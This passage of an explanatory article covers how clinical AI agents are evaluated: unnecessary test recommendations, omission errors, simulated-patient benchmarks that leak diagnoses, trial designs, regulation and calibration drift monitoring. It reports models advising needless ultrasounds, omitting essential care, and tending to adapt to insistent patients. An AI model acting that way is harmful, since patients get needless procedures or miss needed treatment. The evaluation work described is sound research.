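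UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports that each recommendation had ten scenarios where the intervention was unnecessary and five where it was justified. Six models ran each scenario three times, so each recommendation had 180 responses to scenarios where the intervention was unnecessary.

| Recommendation | Responses | Needless interventions | Rate |
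|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram | 180 | 51 | 28.3% |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 180 | 77 | 42.8% |
| The other 13 | 2,340 | about 18 | 0.8% |
| All | 2,700 | about 146 | 5.4% |

The two recommendations account for almost 90% of the needless interventions. The thyroid errors are also debatable because the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about when to examine such small nodules. A model that follows one guideline makes an "error" under the other. For a disputed test like this, an agent would do better to explain the disagreement than to give a firm answer.

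An agent might detect such disputes by consulting several different models. In the same disputed situations, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time, according to *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian press account. Ariel told ynet that each model seldom changed its answer across the three runs. Asking one model repeatedly would therefore have given a false impression of certainty, as in the earlier examples where repeated samples agreed on a mistake.

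The models received single questions, all in English. Another AI system marked the answers, and physicians then checked its marks. The researchers did not test whether a model would hold back when an anxious patient insists on a scan, which may be the harder problem because LLMs tend to adapt to the person they are talking to.

A test of more open-ended advice found the opposite weakness. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that omissions, such as failing to order an essential blood test or arrange follow-up, made up 76.6% of the severe errors in a study by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. The researchers tested 31 AI systems on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They scored the systems using specialists' ratings of how much each of 4,249 possible actions would help or harm the patient.

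The two studies are compatible, because an agent could easily do well on the Choosing Wisely scenarios and badly on the specialist cases. Each Choosing Wisely scenario concerns one intervention that the patient may not need, while the specialist cases require the model to identify everything the patient needs.

The researchers also scored an imaginary system that always recommended doing nothing. It would have caused severe harm in one of every 3.5 cases, compared with one in 4.5 for the worst real system and one in 11.5 for the best. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. GPT-5 was very restrained by default and gave safer advice when told to be less cautious, while the less restrained Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more dangerous advice when told to be more cautious. An instruction to "be careful" can therefore help one model and harm another, so a hospital would have to measure its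 effect on both kinds of error.

Omissions can also be concentrated in one kind of question. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, all the models explained radiology terms correctly more than 97% of the time. But on questions in the "Diagnostic Confidence" category, GPT-4o mini left out something important in 30.2% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for Grok. An average across all questions would partly hide this weakness.

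### When the simulated patient knows the diagnosis

Most of these tests give the model a written case. Testing how an agent gathers information requires a patient who can answer questions, usually simulated by an LLM. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-Inquire, a benchmark built from 915 real cases. The agent can question a simulated patient, order tests from a second simulator or submit a diagnosis, but it can't escalate. A third model grades the diagnosis from 0 to 100, and the benchmark also records the number of turns and their cost.

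When an agent asks a question that the case file doesn't answer, Med-Inquire's simulated patient invents an answer that is medically reasonable and consistent with the true diagnosis. This keeps the conversation realistic, but the invented answers can leak information about the diagnosis.

Suppose 10% of patients have a pulmonary embolism. As in the earlier network, 40% of patients with an embolism have a swollen leg, compared with 5% of other patients. If a patient's file doesn't mention the leg, the simulator might answer "yes" for 90% of the patients with an embolism and 1% of the others, because a swollen leg fits the diagnosis it was given.

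| Answer about the leg | Probability of embolism, real patient | Probability of embolism, simulated patient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47% | 91% |
| No | 6.6% | 1.1% |

An agent that learned from these simulated patients could be perfectly calibrated in the simulator but badly overconfident in a hospital. After a "yes", it would report 91% when the true figure was 47%. It would also stop asking questions too early, because one would seem to be enough. As with DDXPlus, testing it on more simulated patients would not reveal the problem.

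EvoClinician, the agent in the same paper, may be especially exposed to this problem. After each case, it receives the grade and the cost, and one LLM labels every question and test as useful or wasteful. Another LLM turns those labels into rules and memories for later cases. One example in the paper is a rule to ask any patient with a scalp lump whether it has been there since birth. If a file doesn't say when the lump appeared, a simulator that has been told the lump is congenital will probably answer "since birth", and the question will look more useful than it is. A hospital also could not give the agent a grade after each case, because the true diagnosis may take weeks to emerge.

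Med-Inquire instead returns "not available" when a test result is missing. This avoids invented results but, as with LA-CDM, can reveal what the original doctors suspected. To limit the problem of invented answers, designers could have the simulated patient say "I don't know", or draw missing answers according to how often they occur in real patients with the disease. They could also report accuracy separately for cases in which the patient had to invent an answer.

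### From old records to clinical trials

Each kind of test removes some of these doubts and leaves others.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Which questions the agent asks and when it stops | Whether real patients would give the same answers |
| Old records | Accuracy and calibration on real findings | What unrecorded tests and treatments would have done |
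| Silent trial | Performance on current patients, with the data available at the time | How clinicians and patients would respond |
| Prospective trial | Whether care with the agent leads to better outcomes | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Old patient records contain real test results and errors, but testing a new treatment policy on them requires off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how the policy would perform using outcomes from treatment decisions made under a different one. The records may also contain information that clinicians did not have when they made a decision. For example, a discharge letter written after the diagnosis might mention an early symptom that no one had recorded at admission.

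In a silent trial, the agent receives data from current patients, but clinicians never see its output. The hospital can compare the agent's predictions with later diagnoses and count the cases it would escalate each day, which helps predict alert fatigue. Nobody acts on a wrong answer, so the trial exposes patients to little risk.

A silent trial tests a classifier under nearly the same conditions as real use. An agent is harder to test this way because it can't ask a patient a question or order a scan without affecting their care. It receives only the findings that doctors chose to collect, so the results of tests it would have ordered may be missing. The hospital could record the agent's first request for each patient and ask clinicians whether it was reasonable, but it would not learn what the agent would have done with the result.

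A prospective trial follows patients whose care the agent can affect, ideally with patients or clinics randomly assigned to use it or not. This is the most direct way to find out whether the agent helps, but measuring rare harms requires many patients. A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed severe disease from 2% to 1%. A smaller trial might show that diagnosis became faster but provide almost no evidence about safety.

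Trials of uncertainty-aware agents should also record the agent's confidence in each decision, which cases it escalated, and how clinicians handled those cases. Without these records, researchers could not tell whether the uncertainty estimate contributed to a good result, or whether the agent or the handover was at fault for a bad one. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials of LLMs despite their model's strong results, because they tested only reasoning from text.

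Some harms appear only after clinicians have worked with AI for a while. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the detection rate for precancerous lesions was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if AI does weaken skills, an agent that handles easy cases and escalates hard ones could slowly make the clinicians who take those cases less reliable, and tests of the agent alone could not detect this.

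### What regulators ask for

In the United States, some of these tools can reach patients without a regulator reviewing such evidence. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support on January 6, 2026. Many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories would probably have needed the agency's approval before, but could now enter clinics without it. That month, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions autonomously.

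For a tool to avoid review as a medical device, one of the agency's main conditions is that clinicians can explain and trace its output. Traceability is useful, but a traceable answer can still be wrong. Decision2Care's mistaken diagnosis of cholecystitis came from an ultrasound report that any clinician could have looked up. To decide whether to act on the diagnosis, the clinician would also need to know how often such diagnoses are right.

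Goodman and Morgan worry most about agents that work alone and call a doctor for unusual cases. This works only if the agent recognises its own limits, which they consider one of the weakest skills of current AI. They compare the human supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office. Developers can train agents to be more cautious, but companies may have little incentive unless regulators require it.

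They also call for studies of the handover. A long list of possible diseases could lead clinicians to order too many tests, and a short one could leave out the disease that matters. Large trials in ordinary clinics could measure these effects, but companies will own much of the data, so independent researchers will need them to share it.

### Detecting drift after release

An agent that was well calibrated at release can become overconfident later. This can happen when a new disease spreads, the hospital begins to treat a different population, a laboratory changes its equipment, or a company updates the LLM behind the agent. To detect overconfidence, the hospital has to keep comparing the agent's confidence with its accuracy.

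Suppose an agent makes 200 diagnoses a month at 90% confidence. If it is still calibrated, it should be right about 180 times, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 4.2.$$

If the agent is right only 165 times, the shortfall is 3.5 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. Because the hospital checks every month, it shouldn't set the alarm to go off at too small a shortfall. With an alarm at two standard deviations below the expected number, a perfectly calibrated agent would have about a 43% chance of causing at least one false alarm in two years.

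An alarm set at a high level can miss a slow decline. If accuracy falls to 85%, the expected shortfall is 10 diagnoses a month, or 2.4 standard deviations, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would usually not go off. Adding up the results over time makes the decline easier to see. After six months, the expected shortfall is 60 diagnoses and the standard deviation is 10.4, which makes the decline almost impossible to miss. The hospital should keep separate totals for severe diseases and for important patient groups.

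All of this requires true diagnoses, which the hospital will usually learn more often for escalated cases because a clinician has examined them. The most dangerous errors are in the cases the agent kept. A random audit can find them, but it has to be large. Decision2Care kept 269 cases and misdiagnosed 4 of them, so an audit of one in ten would contain 0.4 errors on average and usually find none.

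The agent's own influence on care can also distort the comparison. Suppose it correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk of dying without treatment, clinicians treat them, and only 20% die. The agent then appears to have overestimated the risk. If the developers retrained it on these outcomes without accounting for the treatment, it would learn that such patients have only a 20% risk and might stop recommending the treatment that lowered it. The record therefore has to include what the agent recommended and what the clinicians did.

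Some warning signs appear before the diagnoses are known, such as a sudden change in the agent's average confidence, in the number of missing findings or in the share of cases it escalates. For example, a hospital would notice within days if Decision2Care began to keep far fewer cases, as it did without the decisive test results. But these figures would not change if an agent made new errors with its usual confidence, so they can't replace the audit.

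An update to the underlying LLM is easier to check if the company announces it, because the hospital then knows when it happens. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and compare their errors, confidence and escalations before switching. If the new version is overconfident, the hospital can keep the old one, recalibrate the new one, or require a clinician to confirm every diagnosis until there are enough new cases to recalibrate it.
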